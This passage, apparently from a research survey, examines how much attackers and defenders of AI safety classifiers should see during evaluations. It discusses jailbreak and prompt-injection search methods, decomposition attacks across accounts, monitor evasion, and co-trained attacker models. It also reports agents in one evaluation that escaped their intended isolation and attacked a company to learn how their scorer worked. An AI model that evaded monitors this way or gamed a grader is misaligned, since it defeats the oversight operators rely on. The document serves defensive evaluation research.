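An attacker without a payload history also has trouble knowing which of its successes would work again. In another example, GPT-Red had the harmless task of making a model name the wrong car brand. It wrote a script that submitted five versions of a payload five times each and counted the answers. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. An attacker that saw only that one success, with no record of the four failures, could not have told the fifth version apart from the reliable ones.

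### Where memory survives the rule

Deleting earlier payloads from what the attacker sees removes only one copy of the record, because the attacker may also keep notes. A human attacker remembers what worked even without them, and a program can save its results to a file.

Software for automated red-teaming usually keeps such notes on purpose. In the tool documented in LangWatch's *Module scenario.red_team_agent*, the attacker has a private history with scores and summaries of the target's replies, separate from the conversation that the target sees. When the target refuses outright, the tool can delete the exchange from the target's history, so the attacker can try again with a target that has no record of refusing. By default, this can happen up to ten times in a conversation of 30 turns. This is the opposite of isolating the attacker, because only the target loses its record of the exchange.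 The tool does require a new attacker for each test run, however. It stops with an error if somebody reuses one, because the old history, scores and attack plan would get mixed up with the new ones.

An attacker with a web connection could also look up other people's notes on a defence, even one it had never met before. CAISI reported that some models with internet access had solved hacking exercises by finding published solutions. It identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 on a set of 40 exercises.

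Several accounts can also share one record. Suppose a referee allows each account a single query on the cut-off classifier, and ten attackers pool their verdicts. If each waits for the earlier verdicts before submitting, they find the cut-off exactly, as one attacker with ten queries would. If all ten submit at once, at evenly spaced levels, they narrow 1,000 possible cut-offs to about 91. A second batch of ten leaves about nine, and a third leaves one. The attackers need 30 queries instead of ten, but none of them has kept a history of more than one payload.

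Attackers that run in parallel may find a way to share results even when nobody gives them one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 hacking evaluation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software repository they could all reach. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

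An attacker's weights can also store information about past payloads, because reinforcement learning adjusts them to make payloads like the successful ones more likely. Even if the attacker starts every later test with an empty history, its first payload reflects the earlier rounds. If training raises p from 1% to 5%, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, where it previously needed about 100. Some of the stored information is specific to one opponent. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed defending model, the attackers did well against that model but worse against others.

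Finally, what an attacker has learned can be stored in the payload itself. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. Anyone could submit such a payload without having a record of the tests that produced it.

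### Which attackers the rule can bind

A referee can enforce the rule on an attacker program that it runs itself, but it has to start a fresh copy for every payload, keep the weights fixed, cut off the network and erase all storage that the next copy could read. It also has to decide what counts as one payload, because in a multi-turn attack the conversation is itself a history. *MT-JailBench* lists the use of the model's previous responses among the decisions such attacks depend on. Counting each message as a payload excludes these attacks from the test, while counting a whole conversation as one lets the attacker keep a short history.

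For human attackers, the rule would require a different person for each payload, with no contact between them, so a test with 100 payloads would need 100 people. A more realistic rule for people is a small query budget, which limits how much payload history they can remember.

Nobody can stop the users of a public product from keeping a payload history. The operator of a classifier that guards such a product should therefore assume sequential search when estimating the effort needed to reverse-engineer it, even if every attacker in the evaluation had to start afresh.

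## What the defender may see of the attacks

The referee also has to decide what to tell the defender's developers. They could study the test payloads in advance, receive a score after each run, or learn nothing until the end. Withholding the payloads keeps the result meaningful, but a defender that sees too little loses one of its best ways to catch an attacker.

### Why builders do not see the test attacks

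A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Suppose a red team writes 500 phishing requests for the builders to train on, and usually opens them with a fictional story. A classifier can then score well by blocking fictional stories. It will also do well on new requests from the same team, but it may let through a plainly worded phishing request from someone else, and it will block harmless requests from novelists.

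Public collections of attacks cause the same problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations instead of the text. The usual test mixes all the datasets and holds out some prompts from each. Fomin's harder test holds out each whole dataset in turn and trains on the rest. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the harder one, which means they ranked roughly 20 times as many pairs in the wrong order in the harder test.

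Fomin, of the security company Zenity, attributes the gap largely to features that identify the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly without detecting an attack. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. Part of the gap may instead come from datasets with unusual kinds of attack, which would be hard for any classifier that had not been trained on those kinds.

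*GuardNet* (2026) reports a steeper fall on a smaller scale. One version of that detector did well on data like its own but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1.)

Not every detector fails in this way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four families of attack was left out of training in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen family on average, with no false alarms. These attacks share a narrow aim, which may make them easier to recognise. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from a single pool, so the detector could have succeeded partly by recognising that pool. Fomin's method would have held out the harmless sources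 too.

A referee who wants to know how a defender will cope with new attackers should therefore hold out all the payloads from some sources. The test is much easier if the referee holds out only some of a team's payloads and the builders have studied the rest.

### How one-bit answers wear out a test set

Secrecy also wears off if the builders can take the test repeatedly, even when the referee reports only one bit each time.

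Suppose the referee labels each of 1,000 test items "harmful" or "harmless" by tossing a coin. The labels follow no pattern, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new items. A builder submits 100 lists of random guesses, and the referee reports only whether each list scored above or below half.

A random list gets 500 items right on average, with a typical deviation of about 16. The lists that score above half get about 513 right on average. Those below half get about 487 right, so reversing all their guesses raises their average to about 513 too. The builder now has 100 lists that are each right about 51.3% of the time, and takes their majority answer for each item. Because the votes are independent, their small advantages over chance add up, and the majority is right about 60% of the time.

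Measured accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but the builder has learned nothing that would help with a new payload. If the builder discards the lists that scored below half instead of reversing them, measured accuracy still rises to about 57%.

With k submissions and n test items, the accuracy from reversing and combining is roughly

1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n),

as long as k is well below n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of k/n. Four times as many submissions nearly double it, to a measured accuracy of about 69%. Using 10,000 items instead of 1,000 cuts the gain from 100 submissions to about three points.

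Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that a version of this attack produces an error of at least the order of √(k/n). They studied public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, such as Kaggle's, which reported scores to five decimal places. Rounding the scores more coarsely does not stop the attack, because the attack uses only whether each score is above or below one half. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 random labels determined the public score. The combined submission did much better than chance on these labels and remained at about 50% on the other 8,000.

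A builder who tries many small changes to a classifier and keeps those that the referee marks as better is also selecting for luck, even though real builders do not submit random guesses. How fast this happens depends on the referee's threshold. If the referee had reported only whether each list scored above 90%, every random list would have received the same answer, and the builder would have had nothing to combine. Feedback on individual items is far more damaging, because a single run in which the referee marks each of the 1,000 answers right or wrong reveals every label.

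### Two ways to make a test last

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds small changes in the score. The referee privately computes each submission's accuracy and compares it with that team's best published score. If the accuracy is higher by more than a set margin, the referee publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the referee repeats the old score.

With a margin of five percentage points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes. In the coin-toss example, once the published score is 50%, a random list has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating it by the margin, so a hundred lists would most likely all receive the same answer. But a builder who makes a real three-point improvement will not find out.

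Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score is, with high probability, wrong by no more than a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For a test with 1,000 items, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises this bound by only about 12%. But the guarantee is loose for small tests, because the expression already equals 0.23 for 100 submissions and 1,000 items. The Ladder did better than this guarantee in the simulation with 4,000 labels, where its error was about what chance would produce.

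They also recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version that sets the margin automatically. The order of the leading teams hardly changed, so withholding small improvements did little harm. But the competition had shown little overfitting in the first place, which suggests that ordinary participants overfit to a test much more slowly than a deliberate attacker does.

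The limit applies to each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant can partly evade the limit by using several accounts, and the number of test items needed for the same accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams sharing their scores with each other would have the same effect.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a more general method, the reusable holdout. It compares performance on the builders' own training data with performance on the referee's secret test set:

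1. The builder submits a classifier.
2. The referee calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the secret set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the referee returns the training accuracy. The builder could have calculated that figure alone, so the answer reveals only one bit, that the classifier has not overfitted.
4. If they differ by more, the referee returns the accuracy on the secret set with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the referee stops answering.

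The referee also adds noise to the threshold, so no single test item has much influence on the answers. A builder who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions, because only failures use up the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with random labels. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 random features because they seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the secret set, which had 10,000 items each. When the analyst reused the secret set in the ordinary way, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true value. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The threshold and noise in these experiments were smaller than the proof requires, so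 the results support the method but don't confirm its formal guarantee.

A stricter version returns only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a fixed number of failures. If the referee allows 100 tests and at most three failures, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers. That is about 17 bits, compared with 100 bits without the limit on failures.

Both methods assume that the test items are a random sample from the same source as the cases the classifier will face later. They keep a score valid as an estimate of performance against that source, but not against a new kind of attack, so a referee who uses them still needs held-out sources.

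### What a defender without a history misses

The rules so far concern the builders. The strictest form of isolation also denies the running classifier any record of earlier payloads.

A defender that sees each payload in isolation cannot notice a search. When an attacker looks for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, the payloads become more and more alike, and the last few differ by a single level. Each verdict may be correct, but the search is visible only in the sequence of payloads.

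Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed using that sequence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They studied attacks on an image classifier in which the attacker starts from one picture and makes many small changes until the classifier mislabels it. Their detector works alongside the classifier:

1. It saves every query from each user for a limited time.
2. A neural network, the encoder, converts each image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike end up close together.
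3. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar saved queries and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack.
5. The service bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which one triggered the ban.

Researchers tested the detector against two known attacks. Both always succeeded, one after an average of 325,200 queries and the other after 14,720. But the detector flagged them 6,377 and 288 times respectively, or about once every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate for a method that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one mislabelled image. When the researchers altered the images to disguise the resemblance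 between queries, the attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

The detector cannot catch an attacker who prepares an input on a similar classifier elsewhere and submits it once, because a single submission leaves no sequence to detect.

False alarms are harder to judge. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, which would mean a thousand false alarms a day on a service with a million daily queries. They calculated this rate by sending training images in random order, but real users often send similar queries in a row, such as ten nearly identical drafts of an email they are polishing with a language model.

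Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analyzed this conflict formally in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms. Until then, developers had mostly chosen the encoder and threshold by trial and error. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that these defenses are not yet secure against black-box attacks.

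### Monitoring conversations, accounts and batches

Related payloads sent to a language model may not look alike. An attacker can divide a harmful task into parts that each seem harmless, submit them separately and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that many existing defences had difficulty detecting such attacks, while defences that tracked all of a user's queries showed promise.

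More recent results are less encouraging. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a monitor that reads the whole conversation after every turn and raises an alarm when the accumulated signs of harm become strong enough. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful attack. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of these, compared with 15% of the other conversations. Such a monitor depends on harmful conversations looking worse with each turn, which doesn't happen when an attacker asks a series of polite, ordinary questions.

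Monitoring queries together should work better against attacks that need many of them. The automated one-bit attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) set off many flags that such monitoring might detect. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that current monitoring of this kind probably detects attacks only after they have happened. Attackers also spread their queries over several accounts in different places, which makes it hard to tell which queries belong together.

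*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) shows why the last problem is so difficult. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless-looking part of a task. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so no rule based on the requests alone can distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of what each request is for.

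The defender can still do well if the attacker follows a fixed plan without retrying and ordinary users make similar requests from accounts that the service recognises. Requests from new accounts then stand out. If ordinary users also arrive on new accounts, the defender can stop the attacker only by blocking those users too. Sun and colleagues prove that once the attacker can retry and learn from the verdicts, the defender can no longer do well even in the first case.

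Ten defences were tested on 91 tasks. To count as usable, a defence could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces of work and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task the defences had not seen, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

In another comparison, an attacker that learned only whether its attempts were blocked or allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, while one with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time. This suggests that past verdicts help an attacker even without scores or replies, although part of the difference may come from being able to retry.

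Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable identification of users or a cost for opening new accounts. A referee can easily supply the identification because it knows which payloads come from the same attacker. But perfect account labels would give the defender an advantage it would lack in a public service. Without any labels, the test excludes a form of monitoring that most services could use at least in part.

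### Giving the defender the attack logs

In other evaluations, the defender sees far more. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a red team and a blue team of language models take turns, and the blue team receives a record of each successful attack. The red team can probe the system but does not see the reasoning behind the defence. Both teams start each round with no memory of the previous one, so what the blue team has learned is kept only in the repaired system.

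One of their two experiments used a guardrail that screens requests to a language model. The red team worked from a list of harmful requests and had up to 30 attempts to get each one past the guardrail. The blue team then received the successful payloads, looked for common patterns and wrote new blocking rules. It also tested the rules on three harmless prompts for each harmful one, to avoid blocking harmless requests.

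Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests for which the red team found a successful attack fell from 100% to 55%. The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11, while the false alarm rate stayed very low. Later versions of the guardrail also stopped more of the payloads from earlier rounds.

The other experiment concerned ten security flaws in a web application for pharmacies. After each successful attack, the red team reported the file, the faulty code and the cause, and the blue team wrote a repair. After five rounds, the blue team had fixed nine of the ten flaws without breaking the application. Huang and colleagues compared this with a group of cooperating models that had no red team. In up to 60% of cases, that group stopped the attack only by making the service fail, for example by deleting important files. It also used more computation, 6.3 million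 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) compared with 5.1 million.

A detailed report makes this kind of repair easier because the defender can see where to look. If the blue team had learned only that an attack had succeeded, it would have had to search the whole application. However, the comparison does not isolate the value of the report, because the other group had no attacker. A better test would keep the red team and vary only how much of its record the blue team receives.

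It is also unclear how far the guardrail had adapted to one attacker. The red team wrote new payloads in every round, after the blue team had updated its rules, so the 45% does not come from memorising old payloads. But the same attacking program, using the same models, wrote all of them, and the new rules may partly fit the kinds of payload it tends to write. Huang and colleagues also tested the guardrail on four outside collections of attacks, where it improved. On one of these it started at 96% and rose to 99%, so there was little room to see a difference. These collections are fixed lists, so the results do not show how the guardrail would do against a different attacker that could adapt to it.

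## What an attacker fails to learn from sparse feedback

Huang and colleagues used the same red-team models against their guardrail from start to finish. Other developers train the attacker alongside the defender so that both improve. An attacker that receives only verdicts has little to learn from. This can also hurt a defender that trains on the attacker's payloads, since weak payloads give it little practice.

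### The information in a rarely positive verdict

As the toy classifiers showed, a verdict carries a full bit only when blocking and allowing are equally likely. If 1% of payloads get through, "allowed" carries log2(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits, because it is so unexpected, while "blocked" carries log2(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits. The average is

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

About 12 such verdicts give the attacker as much information as one verdict with even odds of success. More than four-fifths of that information comes from the rare successes, so an attacker that has not yet succeeded has learned very little.

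An attacker searching a range can halve it with each query, which makes both answers equally likely. Somebody writing phishing requests has no scale to halve, so they cannot deliberately write a request with an even chance of getting through.

### Learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For an attacker, the output is a payload. When the only feedback is the defender's verdict, the simplest reward is 1 for an allowed payload and 0 for a blocked one.

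A single reward is hard to interpret, because some harmful requests are much harder to get past a defender than others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by comparing several attempts at the same request. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used it at Microsoft to train both attackers and defenders, in a system called AdvGRPO. Each attempt in a group gets an advantage,

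advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose an attacker makes 16 attempts at one request and a single payload gets through. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful payload has an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others has −0.26. If the defender blocks all 16 or lets all 16 through, every reward equals the average and the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group about which payloads work.

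If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%. The table gives this chance for other success rates.

| Attempts that succeed | Average information per verdict | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 3% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 44% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

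Larger groups are less likely to fail completely, but each one uses more of the query budget. With 10,000 queries and a 1% success rate, an attacker gets about 93 informative groups of 16 or about 74 informative groups of 64. Either way, it has about 100 successes to learn from.

The verdict is also a poor reward because defenders allow harmless payloads, so an attacker rewarded for getting through can learn to ask for something harmless instead. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by multiplying two scores, one for how specific and convincing the defender's answer is and one for how well it fulfils the original request. But any clear refusal makes the product zero, so the attacker still learns nothing from a group of 16 refused payloads.

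### Rewards that reveal nothing about the defender

A referee can give the attacker some feedback without disclosing anything about the defender. In AdvGRPO, a judge also scores the payload itself on whether it keeps to the harmful request, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. Two blocked payloads can then receive different rewards, so the attacker can learn even from a group in which every payload failed. One attacker, built on Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on none of the test requests in one collection before training and on 79% of them afterward. Its reward also included a graded score for the defender's replies, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with the payload scores alone.

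Some attackers need training before they face a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *MAGIC* that an ordinary model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. This training required no queries to the defender.

These methods produce an attacker that is willing to attack and stays on the subject, but it still has to learn which attacks work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had been further trained not to refuse. With a single message, it got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 22.5% of requests, about the same as the unmodified model. An attacker built on the same model and trained against GPT-4.1's replies succeeded on 79%.

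### Attackers that see the opponent's internal state

An earlier paper, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2023), measured how much faster an attacker learns when it can see inside its opponent. The attackers were programs trained to beat other programs at simulated football. Black-box attackers saw only the state of the game. White-box attackers also saw the activations inside the opponent's network, or its probabilities for its next move and its estimate of how well it was doing, or all three.

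The attackers with access to the activations played as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. Those with access to only the move probabilities and the estimate also outperformed the black-box attackers. These results are averages over 20 opponents.

The tenfold difference shows what internal access adds for attackers who already have plenty of feedback. Even the black-box attackers watched the whole game and received rewards for moving the ball forward as well as for goals, which is far more feedback than learning only whether a payload got through. The experiment therefore does not measure how much an attacker loses when it receives only that result.

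Casper and colleagues also trained simulated robots while attackers interfered with their movements. Robots trained against white-box attackers tended to cope better when the researchers later changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground. The researchers kept only the best 20 of the 40 robots trained under each condition, so the result may not hold for typical training runs.

### GPT-Red and nearly full feedback

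OpenAI gave GPT-Red, the attacker it described in July 2026, much more information than a verdict. GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. According to Wallace and colleagues, it usually sees the user's latest message and the original document or tool result where it will hide its attack. It can test drafts on the defender and receive the feedback described earlier, including token likelihoods and judges' comments. Sometimes it sees the defender's full trajectory, a record of everything the defender did after reading the draft.

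GPT-Red does not see the defender's weights and has a limited number of queries. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but the token likelihoods would make it grey-box in Hong and colleagues' terms.

Each round of training starts with a task, a defender and a place where the attacker, GPT-Red, may insert text. GPT-Red tests its drafts and submits a final version, and the training program discards the test queries. Automatic checks reject, without reward, any attack that changes something a real attacker could not reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its aim, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

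The attacker's final reward for a prompt injection is therefore still close to a single bit. The additional feedback helps GPT-Red improve the payload before it receives that reward. If testing drafts raised an attacker's success rate from 1% to 20%, the share of uninformative groups of 16 would fall from 85% to 3%.

Wallace and colleagues compared attackers with and without access to the defender, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack without access, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red, which also had access, did best. Access gave GPT-5.5 both feedback and extra tries, so the comparison does not separate their effects. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of queries, which suggests that training taught it to make better use of the defender's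 answers.

Even with this much feedback, attackers that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged them to probe each one for its weaknesses. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. An attacker that gets one query per defender and keeps no history cannot probe this way, so at best it learns a payload that works reasonably well on average.

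OpenAI could safely disclose so much because it controlled both the attacker and the defender. Whatever GPT-Red learned about the company's models would stay inside the company as long as GPT-Red did. For similar reasons, CHASE releases its defender but not its attacker.

### How GPT-5.6 did on held-out attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the entire area of programming tasks in which the model works with files and tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

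In another test, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the scenarios of the 2025 contest. Its success rate fell with each model, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the contest's collection, once staff had corrected a grading error. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in one category of direct attacks that GPT-Red had devised, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

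OpenAI evaluated its own models and used its own attacker in most of these tests. As with Huang and colleagues' guardrail, GPT-5.6 may have adapted to that attacker's habits, and the attacks from other sources are a fixed list, in this case written by people. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused.

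### Hidden reasoning and unseen replies

Other developers who train attackers and defenders together restrict more of what each side sees. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. In each role, the model reasons privately before producing a payload or reply, which is all the opponent sees. The table compares this arrangement with the others. In all five systems, one model is both defender and target, so a blocked attack is one the model refuses or ignores.

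| System | What the attacker sees while writing | What its reward depends on | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Parts of the task, and often the defender's full trajectory, token likelihoods and judges' feedback | Whether the attack is valid and how far it succeeds | The task with the attack inserted |
| AdvGRPO | The harmful request and a strategy, plus each reply in multi-turn attacks | Graded scores for the reply and the payload | The conversation |
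| MAGIC | The request, plus each reply in multi-turn attacks | Whether the reply is harmful or a refusal, and the payload's format | The payload without the attacker's reasoning |
| Self-RedTeam | The request | Whether the reply is harmful or a refusal, and the payload's format and faithfulness to the request | The payload without the attacker's reasoning |
| CHASE | The request | Whether the defender refuses, and how specific, convincing and relevant its answer is | The rewritten request |

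Markasserithodi and colleagues call their set-up "strictly black-box", and the CHASE attacker never reads a reply. But its reward depends on the reply, and every update stores some of that information in the attacker's weights. A referee who wants to keep a defender secret should therefore treat the reward as a disclosure, even if the attacker receives nothing else.

Self-RedTeam isolates the attacker and defender even less. They share all their weights, so whatever the model learns about attacking is in the same network that later defends. Wen and colleagues use separate models for the two roles, arguing that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions.

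It is unclear whether hiding the reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues compared private reasoning with no reasoning, and found that attacks were less varied without reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without reasoning was safer against some collections of attacks and less safe against others. A Llama model trained without reasoning answered only 53% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, compared with 94% for the full system, which also had additional training on ordinary conversations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of secrecy, which would require testing a version in which each side could read the other's reasoning.

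The evidence is better on whether an attacker should see replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their multi-turn attacker, AdvGRPO, which sees the defender's replies, with SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance. Both attackers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were tested against three defenders that AdvGRPO had not trained against. On requests like those in training, SEMA did better against two of the three. On a different set of requests, AdvGRPO did better against all three, by 9 to 11 percentage points. Training without replies seems to have hurt SEMA little on familiar requests and more on new ones, although the two systems also used different training methods.

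### Weak attacks as training data

A defender that learns by GRPO also needs groups with mixed results. If the reward depends only on refusing, the defender learns nothing from a weak payload that it refuses 16 times out of 16. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with both sides untrained, the defender soon dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing better ones. Training the attacker first gave the defender some failures to learn from.

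Training the attacker beforehand improved the finished defender on average. Attacks from WildJailbreak, an outside collection, succeeded against the defender 32% of the time when the attacker had no prior training and 22% of the time when it did. Success rates on the three other collections were also higher without prior training. But each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the results without prior training varied widely.

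A larger attacker had a similar effect. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender from 32% to 21%. However, the defender also answered only 89% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 96%. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the defender refusing more often.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a weaker attacker produced a defender that resisted more WildJailbreak attacks but answered fewer harmless requests. When the attacker was an ordinary model with no dedicated attack training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting defender 8% of the time, compared with 20% for the full system. That defender answered 88% of harmless requests worded like attacks, while the one from the full system answered 97%. A defender trained without any attacker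 answered only half of them.

This is probably because the attacker in this system also rewrites harmless requests and earns a reward when the defender refuses them. A skilled attacker gives the defender practice in telling disguised harmful requests from innocent ones that look suspicious. With a weak attacker, the defender can do well by refusing anything odd. The attack success rate alone doesn't measure these needless refusals, since a defender that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

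An attacker that keeps adapting also seems to be more useful for training a defender than a fixed set of attacks. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted almost all of them, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a defender trained against an improving attacker. The attacker needs a changing opponent as well. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, while in joint training no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

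OpenAI's experiments support this. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against fixed attackers, some of which could query the defender, and against an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender facing the improving attacker became robust fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests, even compared with defenders whose fixed attackers had query access.

The CHASE results suggest that what the attacker could see during training affects which attacks the defender can later handle. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested their defender against five kinds of attack absent from its training. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing the harmful answer it obtained was. The average score fell by 43%. For AutoDAN, which evolves payloads by mutation, it fell by 51% on one collection of requests and 75% on the other. For PAIR, which reads each refusal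 and rewrites the payload in response, it fell by only 28% and 20%.

They attribute the smaller gain to their defender having trained only on single messages. They also repeated the training with attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker. That defender improved sharply against PAIR, but its average gain over all five kinds of attack was only 29%. The CHASE attacker never reads a refusal, so it cannot write payloads that respond to one, and its defender gets no practice against them.

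## What a test under isolation can show about a defence

A test that uses only the CHASE attacker doesn't show how a defender handles attackers that read a refusal and respond to it. Similarly, if every attack fails in a test under isolation, the defence may be strong, or the attacker may have known too little to find the payloads that work.

### The case for an outsider's view

An evaluator who wants to estimate the risk from outsiders has a good reason to give the attacker only the knowledge and access an outsider would have. If an attack works only when the attacker has read the classifier's weights or can switch off some of the safeguards, counting it as a success overstates that risk.

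Secrecy also gives the operator more time to respond. An attacker who cannot see the classifier's scores needs more queries, and each extra query gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and change the classifier.

How much a result proves depends on whether the attack succeeded. An attacker with more information can always ignore it, so an attack that succeeds under isolation would also succeed with full disclosure. A failed attack under isolation is evidence only about attackers who know equally little. With full disclosure, if skilled attackers who have the weights and design documents all fail, outsiders will probably fail too, but if they succeed, the evaluator still does not know whether an outsider could have.

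### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Security researchers still apply this principle. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Attacker Moves Second* to argue that tests of a language model's defences should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Otherwise the result may reflect the "limitations of the attacker".

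The principle is harder to apply to a classifier, because a classifier has no key. If an attacker learns its rule, the operator has to retrain it, which takes much longer than changing a key, and the new version may share some of the old one's weaknesses.

Someone who favours restricted tests could reply that the principle sets an impossible standard. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. An evaluator who accepted only a defence that withstands every well-informed attacker would probably fail every defence, and would not learn which ones are better.

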